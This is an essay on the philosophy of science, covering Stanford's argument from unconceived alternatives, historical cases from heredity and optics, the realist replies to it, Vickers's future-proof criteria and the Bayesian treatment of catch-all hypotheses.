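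Galton had begun as a supporter. Pearson (1924), in *Darwin and the Pangenesis Experiments*, dates Galton's decision to test the theory to the end of 1869. If gemmules circulate in the blood, transfusing blood between different kinds of rabbit should affect their young. It did not, and Galton stopped believing that the particles circulated. In the 1870s he proposed that a fertilised egg contains a large stock of hereditary particles, which he called the *stirp*. After that, the egg receives "mere nutriment" from the parents, as Pearson quotes him in *Life of Francis Galton*. A few of the particles develop into the cells of the body, while most remain latent and can pass to the next generation. On this view, parent and child are alike because they develop from related stocks.

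In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann separated heredity from the body more sharply, holding that the hereditary material, or *germ-plasm*, passes from one generation's germ cells to the next and that nothing that happens to the rest of the body changes it. Weismann had evidence that Darwin had lacked in the 1840s. Microscopists had found that an egg and a sperm are single cells that fuse, and Weismann had cut the tails off several generations of mice and found that none of their offspring were born with shorter tails.

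Weismann also thought an embryo's cells divide up the germ-plasm as they multiply, so that a muscle cell ends up with only the part needed for muscle. Biologists now think nearly every cell keeps the full set of genes and uses some of them. Hugo de Vries suggested something similar in 1889, but Weismann kept to his own view. Both Galton and Weismann also worked without Gregor Mendel's rules of inheritance, which were published in 1866 but hardly noticed until 1900. A scientific community can therefore overlook a published theory, which is a different failure from being unable to think of it.

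Darwin's case is the clearest of the three, because Galton reached a common-cause theory within a few years of reading about pangenesis, and from much the same evidence. The idea was evidently neither unthinkable nor absurd at the time. Even this case is open to some doubt, because George Romanes, who spent more than five years on unsuccessful experiments connected with pangenesis, later insisted that Darwin had seen the alternative and hoped that an experiment would rule it out.

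The evidence also probably did not support both theories equally, except for someone prepared to doubt reports that animals pass on acquired changes. Darwin took such inheritance as established, and pangenesis could explain it while a pure common-cause theory could not. Galton himself kept a small role for particles from the body, because the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard had reported that guinea pigs made epileptic by injury had epileptic young.

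### What other biologists thought of pangenesis

Darwin's private confidence does not show what biologists in general believed. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, find that even people who admired his theory of natural selection reacted badly to pangenesis. The English critic George Henry Lewes granted that it brought the facts together better than any earlier attempt, but objected that all its elements were inferences. Darwin had based natural selection, by contrast, on demonstrable facts about variation and the struggle for existence. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that Darwin had assumed one unknown after another: that gemmules exist, attract one another in the right ways, and multiply.

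Novick and Scholl think these critics were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* ideal (Latin for "true cause"). Under this standard, scientists may infer that a cause produced a particular effect only after they show that the cause exists and can produce effects of that kind. They must show this with evidence other than how much the cause would explain. A hypothesis that rests on IBE alone therefore deserves investigation but not belief. If biologists generally follow the standard, they already withhold belief from many of the theories that Stanford's argument threatens.

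Hodge gives another reason for the poor reception of pangenesis. Darwin's theory had new cells forming from gemmules. Biologists could still believe this when he devised the theory, but by the 1860s specialists held that new cells arise only when existing cells divide. Some readers may therefore have rejected pangenesis because it was out of date, and might have believed an equally speculative theory that agreed with the latest research. The writings of Lewes and Delpino do support Novick and Scholl, but two critics are not much evidence about a whole profession.

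Their twentieth-century evidence is better. By 1903 Walter Sutton had pointed out that chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus, could explain Mendel's rules. The American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan still had doubts in 1910, and in 1915 he conceded that others might object to his emphasis on chromosomes. His colleague Calvin Bridges did the decisive work, on a gene for eye colour in fruit flies. A white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father normally have red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons, but a few of their daughters have white eyes and a few of their sons have red. Under the microscope, Bridges found that the exceptional daughters had received both of their mother's X chromosomes and none from their father. They had the same parents as the normal daughters and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, so this difference had to be the cause of their white eyes.

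A sceptic could still suggest that some unknown substance travels with the chromosome and is the real cause of heredity. Biologists raised a similar objection when Oswald Avery's group reported in 1944 that DNA could permanently change one type of bacterium into another, suggesting that a trace of protein might be responsible. Avery's group destroyed the effect with an enzyme that breaks down DNA but not protein, and later extracts containing at most 0.02% protein still worked. In 1952 the biologist Daniel Mazia nevertheless warned that researchers were "scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives". Novick and Scholl accept that unconceived alternatives remain in such cases, but argue that these are now much more limited because they concern contaminants and other hidden factors that experimenters know how to look for.

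This seems a good reason to believe that DNA exists and can carry hereditary traits. It is a weaker reason to believe that DNA accounts for all of heredity, and biologists have since found that chemical marks on DNA may account for some of it. Novick and Scholl acknowledge that unconceived causes could still undermine claims of this second sort. Their defence also applies only to sciences in which researchers can isolate a cause or find a natural experiment like Bridges's. It does not challenge the first step of the new induction, since biologists who doubted pangenesis had not necessarily thought of anything better.

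### Whether the argument adds anything to the older one

In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) considers it foolish to deny that scientists usually fail to think of the theories that will replace theirs. But he calls the new induction a "red herring". Many realists already answer the pessimistic meta-induction by saying that some parts of past theories were right and survived. If that answer works, past scientists were right to believe those parts, whether or not they had thought of the later theories. If it fails, the pessimistic meta-induction already threatened realism before Stanford's argument. Chakravartty adds that heredity is a poor test, because nobody could detect or manipulate gemmules or their successors, and a careful realist would never have been strongly committed to them.

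In 2006 Magnus took a similar view, arguing in *What's new about the new induction?* that Stanford's argument only repeats familiar philosophical problems. By 2009 he had changed his mind, partly because some realist answers to the pessimistic meta-induction do not work against Stanford. For example, realists can answer the meta-induction by pointing to many discoveries that nobody has ever overturned, but to answer the new induction they would need many fields in which nobody has thought of a new possibility.

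Magnus also argues that unconceived alternatives *explain* the failures that are merely counted in the older argument. People can consider only a few possibilities at once. Scientists also make progress by working within a shared framework, as Thomas Kuhn described, and would make none if they first tried to list every alternative to it. We should therefore expect scientists to accept workable theories without considering every serious alternative, and later to find that some of the theories they accepted were false.

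Chakravartty is right about realists who already rely on the surviving parts of theories, if they can identify those parts in advance. For everyone else, Magnus has the better case. His explanation also gives us reason to worry most about theories that scientists reached by eliminating rivals from a short list, whereas a bare count of failures gives no reason to doubt one theory more than another. But Magnus acknowledges that a realist could accept Kuhn's picture and still hold that the shared frameworks lead scientists to approximately true theories.

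### Missing a rival and having one to miss

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects to the inference from alternatives missed in the past to alternatives being missed now. He thinks the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing serious alternatives when there are any, not that there are any in a particular field today. Being bad at noticing alternatives is no reason to believe that a field has many of them, though it does make the failure to find any weak evidence that there are none.

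Stanford could reply that the record also shows how often there was something to find, since in field after field a serious rival did turn up. That is some evidence about science in general, but it is weak evidence about any one field, because a field whose scientists have already found the right theory has no true rival left to find. Ruhmkorff's point leaves realists with work to do as well, because they need some reason to think that the rivals have run out. (Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that such a reason depends on social and historical facts, such as how long the theory has been around.)

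*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* develops a related difficulty. Stanford exempts inferences in which scientists really have covered the alternatives, but he also says that our intuitions about when we have done so are "spectacularly unreliable". If so, it is hard to know which inferences to exempt. Even a logically complete list of alternatives may not help. Researchers on human origins once debated whether modern humans evolved only in Africa or in several regions at once. These options left no logical gap, but they were too coarse for a useful comparison. Genetic data then led researchers to consider many intermediate theories, with different amounts of interbreeding between modern and archaic populations.

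This makes Stanford's advice hard to follow. Someone who wants to suspend belief only in the vulnerable theories needs a way to identify them, and neither how complete a list of alternatives looks nor a short history of failures in the field does this reliably. It doesn't refute the new induction, since it can be true that some of our lists are incomplete even if we can't tell which.

### Which missed theories count

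The argument works only if past scientists missed *serious* alternatives, and it is hard to say what made a theory serious before anyone had thought of it. Magnus tests this with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. In 1785 every object that physicists had studied moved too slowly to reveal a difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions, so nothing they knew contradicted relativity. Magnus thinks they could still have dismissed it as a sceptical fantasy. Stanford holds that a theory counts as serious if some actual scientific community eventually accepts it. Magnus replies that if we one day woke up outside a computer simulation, we would accept that we had been living in one, but that this possibility gives us no reason to take the idea seriously now.

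*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers three meanings of a "relevant" alternative and finds a problem with each. If a relevant alternative must be objectively probable, or probable according to today's scientists, then most of the theories on Stanford's list don't qualify, because we now think they are false. That leaves only the fact that nobody in each field had yet thought of the current theory, which one could have guessed without studying any history. If a relevant alternative must instead have seemed plausible to the scientists of the time, Stanford has to show how they would have judged a theory they never saw. He also can't fairly supply them with evidence that came later, because even Descartes's demon would be plausible if we had evidence for it.

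The third meaning is closest to what the argument needs, and under it the quality of each case matters more than the length of the list. The heredity case does well by this test because we know that Galton found a common-cause theory plausible in the 1870s. Most other entries on the list would need the same detailed historical work before we could count them.

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, draw a further distinction between alternatives that scientists *could* have conceived and those they could not. They argue that Newton could not have conceived of special relativity. Einstein drew on a nineteenth-century idea of equivalent frames of reference, on experiments with light in moving water, and on a way of analysing concepts learned partly from David Hume. Buonocore and colleagues argue that if Newton could not have conceived of relativity, he did not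 fail at anything, and his case shows only that a successful theory was later replaced. The new induction would then apply only to periods such as the end of the nineteenth century, when the materials for a new theory were available but nobody had put them together.

The distinction matters less for deciding how far to trust a theory than for deciding whether to blame Newton. Today's physicists may also lack a concept they need, and their theories are no more trustworthy if they could not have done better. But it does matter *which* materials were missing. If Newton lacked only the mathematics, his evidence may have supported a rival theory equally well. If he also lacked the evidence that made relativity worth believing, his own theory may have been the best supported at the time, and the case belongs with the older induction. Stanford makes a similar reply about changing standards of plausibility: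 if earlier scientists' standards would have led them to dismiss the better theory, ours may lead us to do the same. Sample suggests in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* that the record also raises a question about what scientists ought to do as inquirers, whatever it implies for realism.

### The same argument applied to philosophy

Mizrahi argues in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* that an induction like Stanford's also counts against Stanford's own conclusion. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their favourite theories. Alan Turing, for instance, proposed in 1950 that a machine that could pass for a human in conversation should count as thinking. Ned Block later objected that a machine could pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Present philosophers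 probably overlook serious objections too, so we should not believe their theories. The view that we should not believe our best scientific theories is itself a philosophical theory, so anyone who accepts Stanford's argument should not believe its conclusion. Mizrahi adds that calling the view scientific would not help, since Stanford's own induction would then apply to it.

Mizrahi thinks that realists need not accept the parallel argument because they reject Stanford's, but if philosophers have a poor record of foreseeing objections, this counts against realism as much as against its rivals, whatever one thinks of Stanford. The parallel is also imperfect, because Stanford's conclusion covers only theories that scientists reached by elimination, and someone who says "your list may be incomplete" does not seem to have eliminated anything. Still, Mizrahi's argument is a fair reminder that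 critics of realism should not be very confident either. Fabio Sterpetti has defended Stanford against it, and Mizrahi maintains in *An absurd consequence of Stanford's new induction over the history of science* that the problem remains.

### Unconceived observations, methods, instruments and values

In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom thinks the argument is stronger without the induction. Realists need a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis before they can say how well the evidence supports a theory, and Rowbottom asks why they are confident that their estimate would stay the same if they knew every alternative. The alternatives scientists missed in the past make the question pressing, but he does not have to show that there will be more.

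He then extends the question beyond theories. Archaeologists in a world where rabbits died out long ago, and nobody knows they existed, might find ancient murals full of what look like ducks and conclude that ducks were sacred. If someone then dug up the remains of a rabbit, it would become clear that the pictures could also show rabbits. Until then, the archaeologists could not have described their evidence correctly.

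Scientists may also misjudge what a theory predicts because they have not thought of the right model or starting conditions. After Newton explained some features of the tides, eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further. Later researchers discovered kinds of wave that nobody had allowed for. This is a more serious problem than a missing theory, because it affects comparisons between the theories we already have. Larry gave the noise a probability of only 0.1 of persisting behind the shield if the magnetic field was its source. Suppose he had overlooked that such shields let slow fluctuations through, and the right figure was 0.6. The evidence would then favour the vibration over the magnetic field by only 1.5 to one, instead of nine to one.

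Methods and instruments limit what evidence scientists can collect. The first recorded blind trials, in which subjects don't know which treatment they are getting, took place in the 1780s, when a French royal commission investigated claims about "animal magnetism". Researchers could have run such trials centuries earlier. Even the standards for judging theories may be incomplete. Scientists prefer simple theories, but what they count as simple has changed, and there may be signs of truth that nobody has recognised yet.

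Rowbottom is persuasive that scientists' rankings are less secure than the ranking premise in the bad lot argument allowed. As an argument against realism, though, the challenge has the weakness that Kitcher saw in bare possibilities. One can always ask why there isn't some unimagined experiment that would change everything, and the question is just as hard to answer for a secure theory as for a shaky one. New instruments can also strengthen an existing theory. In 1960 a physicist proposed testing general relativity with a gyroscope in orbit, and the results, published in 2011, agreed with the theory.

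## Believing parts of a theory, or only its predictions

A theory that scientists will one day replace can still be partly right. Someone who suspects that there is a better theory no one has thought of can still believe the parts of the present theory that the better one would probably keep. *Selective realism* is the view that only some parts of a successful theory deserve belief.

A part of a theory is always at least as probable as the whole. Suppose a physicist gives a theory of light a 30% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, there is an 80% chance that the true theory contains the same equations. The equations then have a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. But the 80% is a judgement about a theory that perhaps nobody has thought of yet, and selective realists have to explain what they base it on.

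### Fresnel's equations

When light hits a sheet of glass, some of it bounces off and the rest goes through. In the 1820s Fresnel worked out how much of it does each. Let i be the angle at which the ray arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Light waves vibrate across their direction of travel. For vibrations parallel to the surface, the amplitude (the size of the vibration) of the reflected wave divided by that of the arriving wave is, ignoring its sign,

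sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

and for vibrations at right angles to those it is

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

The brightness of the light depends on the square of the amplitude. If a ray hits ordinary glass at 45°, r is about 28°, so the glass reflects about 9% of the first kind of light and less than 1% of the second. At about 56° it reflects none of the second kind. Polarised sunglasses reduce glare by blocking the first kind.

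Fresnel thought that light was a vibration of the ether, and that its amplitude was how far the ether's particles moved. His equations also hold in Maxwell's theory, but there the amplitude is the strength of an electric field. Most physicists kept an ether to carry the field until Einstein's work of 1905 persuaded them that they didn't need one, but physicists today still use Fresnel's equations.

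Poincaré thought that theories generally change in this way. He argued in 1900 that equations express real relations between things, while words such as "motion" and "electric current" are only images "substituted for the real objects which nature will eternally hide from us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as *structural realism*, the view that we should believe what a theory implies about the structure of the world, but not its account of what the things in that structure are. Structural realists go further than instrumentalists, because they believe that something unobservable really does stand in the relations Fresnel described.

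Ludwig Boltzmann defended atoms when many physicists considered them a convenient fiction. He pointed out that if the history of science makes hypotheses insecure, it should make equations insecure too, and that physicists had needed assumptions about atoms to construct some of the equations they wanted to keep. Within about ten years, work by Einstein and Perrin on Brownian motion had convinced most of the doubters that atoms exist, so anyone who had believed only the equations would have been too cautious.

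An equation can also survive without describing anything important. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford 2003) gives the example of Galton's law of ancestral inheritance. Galton held that a child gets half of its hereditary material from its parents, a quarter from its grandparents, an eighth from its great-grandparents and so on, with each generation contributing directly. His fractions are still useful for predicting how traits vary on average in a population, but geneticists don't think they describe anything fundamental about inheritance. Fresnel's equations have survived in a much stronger sense, because they still describe how waves behave at a boundary. Someone in 1900 could not have told from the two formulas alone which would survive in this stronger sense.

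### Working posits and entities

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that we should believe a *posit*, something a theory supposes to exist or to happen, if scientists needed it to make a successful prediction. We needn't believe the theory's other posits. Alai's *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?* gives an example. Someone who believes that all swans are white correctly predicts that the next swan in Urbino will be white, even though some Australian swans are black. The prediction needed only the claim that swans in Urbino are white. Psillos argues similarly that Laplace could have corrected the calculation of the speed of sound without supposing that heat is a fluid.

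The ether is harder to dismiss, because Psillos accepts that it contributed to the success of the wave theory. He argues instead that the word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since the field carries light, as physicists needed the ether to do. Psillos thinks they were wrong only about what it was made of. Kitcher likewise argues that the chemist Joseph Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described how light his chest felt after breathing "dephlogisticated air".

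Stanford replies that successful reference gives realists too little, because they wanted to show that we can trust a theory's descriptions. If Priestley could refer to oxygen while being wrong about nearly everything that makes it oxygen, then physicists may be referring to something real when they talk about electrons and still be just as wrong about what electrons are.

Ian Hacking, an *entity realist*, argued in 1983 that we should believe in the things experimenters can use, whatever we think of the theories about them. Physicists, for example, use electrons as tools when they spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge. This is a good reason to believe in electrons, but the argument doesn't apply to dark matter or the remote past, which nobody can manipulate. Experimenters can also be wrong about what they are using. Chemists who heated a calx with charcoal thought they were using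 phlogiston to make metal.

### Knowing which parts in advance

Physicists can easily separate the good parts of Fresnel's theory from the bad ones now that they have a better theory to compare it with. Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, objects that selective realists need a rule they can apply before a better theory arrives. We can't use a rule that works only in hindsight to decide which parts of present theories to believe.

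He also argues that past scientists were bad at making this distinction. Maxwell ended his treatise on electricity and magnetism by insisting that when energy passes between bodies, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists". Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, material fluid. Weismann thought it "inevitable" that an embryo's cells receive different hereditary material, because he couldn't see how else they could develop differently. Later scientists discarded what each of them had considered indispensable.

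These cases count heavily against relying on scientists' own sense of what a theory needs, but less against a realist who works through the derivation of a prediction and checks which assumptions it uses. Maxwell's remark was about what he could conceive, not about which premises Fresnel's equations require. Poincaré also chose correctly before physicists had abandoned the ether. But he had already seen Fresnel's equations carry over from a mechanical theory to an electrical one, which made the choice much easier than it would have been for Fresnel.

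Alai is a realist but thinks it is practically impossible to tell in advance which assumptions are essential. The least a scientist must assume to derive a prediction depends on what else the scientist knows, and later discoveries can show that a weaker assumption would have been enough. Peter Vickers has proposed the more modest task of identifying posits that we can already see are not essential. Realists can then leave those posits out, but this doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are true.

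Other realists rely on especially impressive predictions. Jarrett Leplin argues that success in predicting new kinds of facts shows that a theory is partly true, but accepts that this success doesn't show how much of the theory is true or which parts. Stanford answers that almost any theory is partly true. Creationists, for instance, divide organisms into nearly the same species as biologists do.

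Alai tries to quantify the argument. Adams and Leverrier predicted Neptune's position to within one degree, and a random guess would be that close only 2 times in 360. He concludes that the probability that their essential hypotheses were false was only 1 in 180. This calculation leaves out the base rate. If one candidate theory in 1,000 were true, and 1 in 180 of the false ones made the same prediction, five or six false theories would pass the test for every true one, so a theory that passed would have about a 15% chance of being true. Alai answers that scientists have reliable ways of finding true hypotheses and don't pick them at random. They may, but the problem of unconceived alternatives is a reason to doubt it. He also acknowledges that we can't tell from the calculation which hypotheses were essential.

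### Vickers's test for future-proof science

Vickers has since proposed a rule that people can apply without examining a theory's parts at all. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, the opening chapter of a book published in 2023, calls a claim *future-proof* if it will last as long as science does. He argues that a claim is future-proof if it meets two criteria:

1. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established scientific fact.
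2. Those scientists form a large, international community with a diversity of perspectives.

Meeting both criteria is sufficient but not necessary for a claim to last. According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met both.

The claim that a virus causes COVID-19 should pass easily. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe a June 2023 survey in which they asked scientists whether science had put this claim beyond reasonable doubt. Of the 6,807 who replied, from 30 institutions in 12 countries, 93.2% agreed. Agreement was 95.2% halfway through the survey, so it must have been only about 89% among those who replied later. Two-thirds of the scientists invited did not reply.

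The survey was meant to try out a polling method, not to test the criteria, and it included physicists and geologists as well as people who study viruses. Some who didn't agree may have had no doubts about the virus. One explained that a virus triggers COVID-19 but that the disease has many causes, including lifestyle and other illnesses. Others may think that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. The result is no reason to doubt that a virus causes the disease, but it shows that the 95% threshold is hard to use, because the wording of a question and the choice of respondents can determine whether the result reaches it.

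The second criterion is sensible. From the 1930s to the 1950s, most geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia dismissed continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it, so a poll in one country could have been very misleading. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers also uses this criterion to deal with nineteenth-century physics, in which nearly everyone accepted claims that turned out to be false. He answers that those physicists were not diverse enough, because they were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He suspects that a more diverse community would have been more cautious, and cites research on men's overconfidence, including a study of share trading.

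That is little evidence that more diverse physicists would have doubted Newton. The answer also weakens the historical record that Vickers relies on. If the physicists of 1890 were not diverse enough, few communities before the late twentieth century can have been. Scientists have then had only a few decades to overturn claims that met both criteria, whereas Newton's theory of gravity lasted more than two centuries.

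Alai also objects that Vickers can't fully explain why a consensus should be reliable, and Vickers allows that scientists may join one because others have. Even if every scientist judges independently, they may all agree because none of them has thought of the alternative. A poll counts only the scientists who already have doubts, so it misses those who would doubt the theory if they knew of a better one.

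The rule is most convincing for claims such as "smoking causes cancer", which can stay true however much scientists revise their account of how it happens. Vickers recommends wording claims so that they leave such details open. This makes the claims safer, but the rule then gives little help with detailed theories of matter or space. Vickers himself observes that Stanford and van Fraassen also believe smoking causes cancer.

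### Stanford's instrumentalism

In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford treats a successful theory as a tool for prediction and practical action, unless particular evidence shows that it is also an accurate description. He thinks there is always a reason why such a tool works, though some earlier instrumentalists saw no point in asking for one. If general relativity is true, for instance, Newton's theory works because it gives nearly the same results for slow-moving bodies in weak gravity. Today's theories presumably work for reasons of this kind, but Stanford doubts we can usually tell what the reasons are, or which parts of the theories will last.

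Unlike van Fraassen, Stanford doesn't draw the line between belief and mere use at what people can observe, because scientists also rely on theories to describe observable things, such as supernovae. He is most suspicious of beliefs that depend on eliminating rival theories, as in the new induction, but he has no doubt that bacteria and viruses cause many diseases.

Stanford's main example of a belief that has become secure is that fossils are the remains of living things. Naturalists once disputed this, but he now considers it settled, largely because researchers have studied how dead organisms decay and become preserved, and can extend what they observe to the distant past. He calls this *projective* evidence, and it doesn't depend on having thought of every other way a stone could come to look like a shell.

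Critics doubt that Stanford can defend this position. If instrumentalists believe only a theory's predictions, they seem to have no more reason to dismiss a theory that denies that fossils come from living things than one that denies that dark matter exists. Stanford answers that they can make exceptions when the evidence in a particular case is good enough. But philosophers such as Arthur Fine and Penelope Maddy think that weighing the evidence in particular cases is all anyone should do. If that can settle the question of fossils, they see no need to be suspicious of other theories in general.

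Stanford replies that scientists have always tried to judge each case on its evidence and have often been badly wrong. This is a fair objection to Fine and Maddy, but it also applies to Stanford's own judgement about fossils, unless beliefs based on projective evidence have a better record than other beliefs. They may well have one, but someone would need to examine the history to show it.

Atoms are the hardest case for Stanford's position, since he has argued that the new induction undermines the belief that rocks consist of them. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms into place with a microscope. This seems no worse as evidence than what we have for the origin of fossils, even if physicists are wrong about what atoms are ultimately like. Stanford's position seems more defensible as a matter of degree, so that we have less confidence in a claim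 the more its support depends on having eliminated every rival. He tentatively draws a similar conclusion himself.

### Small changes or deep ones

Stanford has since described the dispute as one about what to expect from the future, using a comparison with nineteenth-century geology. *Catastrophists* such as Georges Cuvier thought great upheavals had shaped the Earth in the past and that it had since grown quieter. *Uniformitarians* such as Charles Lyell thought the forces at work today had always acted with about the same strength and would keep transforming the Earth as thoroughly as before.

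A catastrophist about science thinks that the great revolutions are largely over, and that our best theories contain only minor errors. A uniformitarian expects future changes as deep as the one from Newton to Einstein. Stanford is a uniformitarian, and he points out that many selective realists are too, but they think they can say now which parts of our theories will survive. Stanford thinks that sometimes the equations survive, sometimes the entities and sometimes something else, and that nobody has found a rule that reliably identifies the surviving parts in advance. The disagreement has practical consequences, such as for how much to spend on unorthodox research.

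This dispute is clearer than the one about whether theories are "approximately true", because people can, given enough time, compare their expectations with what happens. But neither side has to expect the same of every science. Stanford allows that history may support more caution about particle physics and cosmology, which concern things far removed from ordinary experience, than about ecology or geology. It is consistent to expect another revolution in the theory of space and time but none in the theory of where fossils come from. Geologists themselves didn't end up wholly on either side. They explain most of the landscape by slow processes, but also accept that an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago.

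## Assigning probability to theories not yet formulated

Someone who expects another revolution in physics should be less confident in today's theories than someone who doesn't. It is difficult to work out how much less with Bayes' rule, because the rule divides probability among hypotheses already formulated, and no one has yet formulated the theory behind the next revolution.

### Completing the list

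Applying Bayes' rule requires P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is a sum over every hypothesis that might be true. A reasoner who leaves some out and makes the priors of the rest add up to 1 is assuming that one of the rest is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 50% of the time and that it does so 60% of the time, giving each a prior of 0.5. After 100 tosses and 70 heads, Bayes' rule gives the 60% hypothesis a probability of about 99.8%. That hypothesis is false, and further tosses will tend to bring its probability even closer to 100%.

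A list of theories becomes exhaustive when we add the catch-all hypothesis that none of the formulated theories is true. The prior probability of the catch-all is the probability that the true theory is missing from the list, which is 1 − q in the notation of the bad lot argument.

Suppose scientists have two theories, H1 with a prior of 0.5 and H2 with a prior of 0.3, and leave 0.2 for the catch-all. An experiment then gives a result that has a likelihood of 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. Its likelihood under the catch-all is some unknown number c. Then

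P(E) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × c = 0.46 + 0.2c

and the posterior for H1 is 0.4 / (0.46 + 0.2c).

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| H2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Catch-all | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| H1 divided by H2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The experiment supports H1 over H2 by the same amount in every column. But the resulting probability of H1 depends on c, and nobody knows the value of c.

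### The two missing numbers

The American statistician Leonard Savage once suggested adding "something else" to the bottom of the list of hypotheses. The British statistician George Barnard replied by asking how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else". "We do not know", he answered, because we can calculate probabilities for the data only from well-defined hypotheses. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, reprints his reply.

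Calculating c would require knowing what the unformulated theories are, because c is an average of their likelihoods, each weighted by the theory's share of the catch-all's prior. Some of these theories would make the experimental result certain, and others would rule it out.

The prior of 0.2 is also hard to justify. Scientists can judge how plausible H1 is by asking how well it fits what they already accept, but the catch-all has no content of its own to judge this way. If they gave the catch-all a prior of 0.5 instead, and kept the priors of H1 and H2 in the same proportion, the posterior probability of H1 could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.87.

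Still, c must lie between 0 and 1, and sometimes that is enough to settle whether H1 is more probable than not. In the original example, it is more probable than not even if c is 1. With the same likelihoods and the same ratio of H1's prior to H2's, this remains true as long as the catch-all's prior is below about 0.30. Someone who wants to know only whether to believe H1 therefore needs a reason to think that the catch-all's prior is below that threshold, but not its exact value or any estimate of c.

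In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed using the catch-all to keep scientists open-minded. He thought they should consider every seriously proposed hypothesis and reserve some prior probability for hypotheses that nobody has proposed. But he didn't want to give the reserve a number. He thought scientists should calculate probabilities only among the hypotheses considered in a particular investigation. This avoids an arbitrary number, but it also means that the reserve doesn't limit how probable H1 can become within the investigation.

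### When a tiny reserve still matters

If the prior reserved for the catch-all is small enough, c can't make much difference. With a prior of 0.001, and everything else in the example kept in proportion, H1 ends at 0.87 whatever c is.

Now suppose the result was very surprising, with a likelihood of 0.0008 under H1 and 0.0002 under H2. It still favours H1 by four to one. But the posterior probability of H1 could now be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.87, because even a reserve of 0.001 is large compared with the result's likelihood under either theory.

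Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, give a more extreme case. Someone has filled an urn with 10¹⁵ balls in one of 26 ways, labelled A to Z. The probability is about a half for A, a quarter for B, and so on down to about 1 in 67 million for Z. In the first 25 cases exactly one ball has a "Z" on it, and in the last case every ball does. You draw a ball at random and find a "Z" on it. If you had ignored the last case as too improbable to matter, A would still have a probability of about a half. When you include it, A's probability falls to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times higher, but this is the one its own numbers give.)

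The same could happen even to the well-supported theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere. If every photograph from space had shown a body with four corners and straight edges, people would have had to take seriously a theory nobody had bothered to mention.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can ignore unknown theories only if we are certain that none of them makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one known theory makes it reasonably probable. A known theory with a high likelihood but a minute prior would not help, so the second condition should require that the catch-all's prior be small compared with what the known theories together contribute to P(E). That contribution is 0.46 in the original example and less than 0.001 in the surprising one.

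They suspect that the history of science includes many cases where neither condition held. When no known theory would have led anyone to expect the evidence, reserving a small probability for unformulated theories is no protection, and the high posterior of the best of the known theories may mean very little.

### Comparing only the theories we have

The unknown c disappears if we divide the posterior of one theory by that of another, because P(E) is the same for both:

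P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.2) = 6.7

Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990) recommends that scientists make only comparisons of this kind. Salmon wanted to reconcile Bayes' rule with Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories, and he took the plausibility judgements that Kuhn emphasised to be priors. He thought nobody could reliably evaluate the catch-all, but scientists don't need to evaluate it if they only want to know which available theory is best supported.

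Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, would often leave out the priors as well, because scientists seldom have objective grounds for them. That leaves the ratio of the likelihoods, 0.8 to 0.2, so the experiment favours H1 over H2 by four to one. Scientists can agree on this ratio even if they disagree about how plausible the theories were before the experiment.

Both proposals avoid the catch-all by giving up absolute support. A ratio of 6.7 to one is compatible with a probability of 0.87 for H1, but if the catch-all had a posterior of 0.9, the ratio would be the same and H1 would have a probability of less than 0.09. Comparisons are enough for choosing which theory to develop, but not for Lipton's doctor, who needs to know whether the best available drug is likely to work.

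### Taking a new theory out of the reserve

When scientists think of a previously unconceived theory, they have to decide how probable it is. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman described a method he called "shaving off", in which the new theory takes its prior from the catch-all and the priors of the older theories don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give a medical example, in which a newly discovered disease becomes a separate hypothesis instead of remaining part of the catch-all.

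Earman worried that, with this approach, successive theories would have to share a shrinking reserve, until a new one started with too low a prior to have much of a chance. Suppose that each new theory takes a quarter of what is left of the original 0.2. The first gets 0.05 and the tenth just under 0.004. But the tenth could still overtake H1 if the evidence favoured it by more than about 133 to one, which a few good experiments might achieve. The worry is more serious if scientists start with a tiny reserve or have to draw on it hundreds of times.

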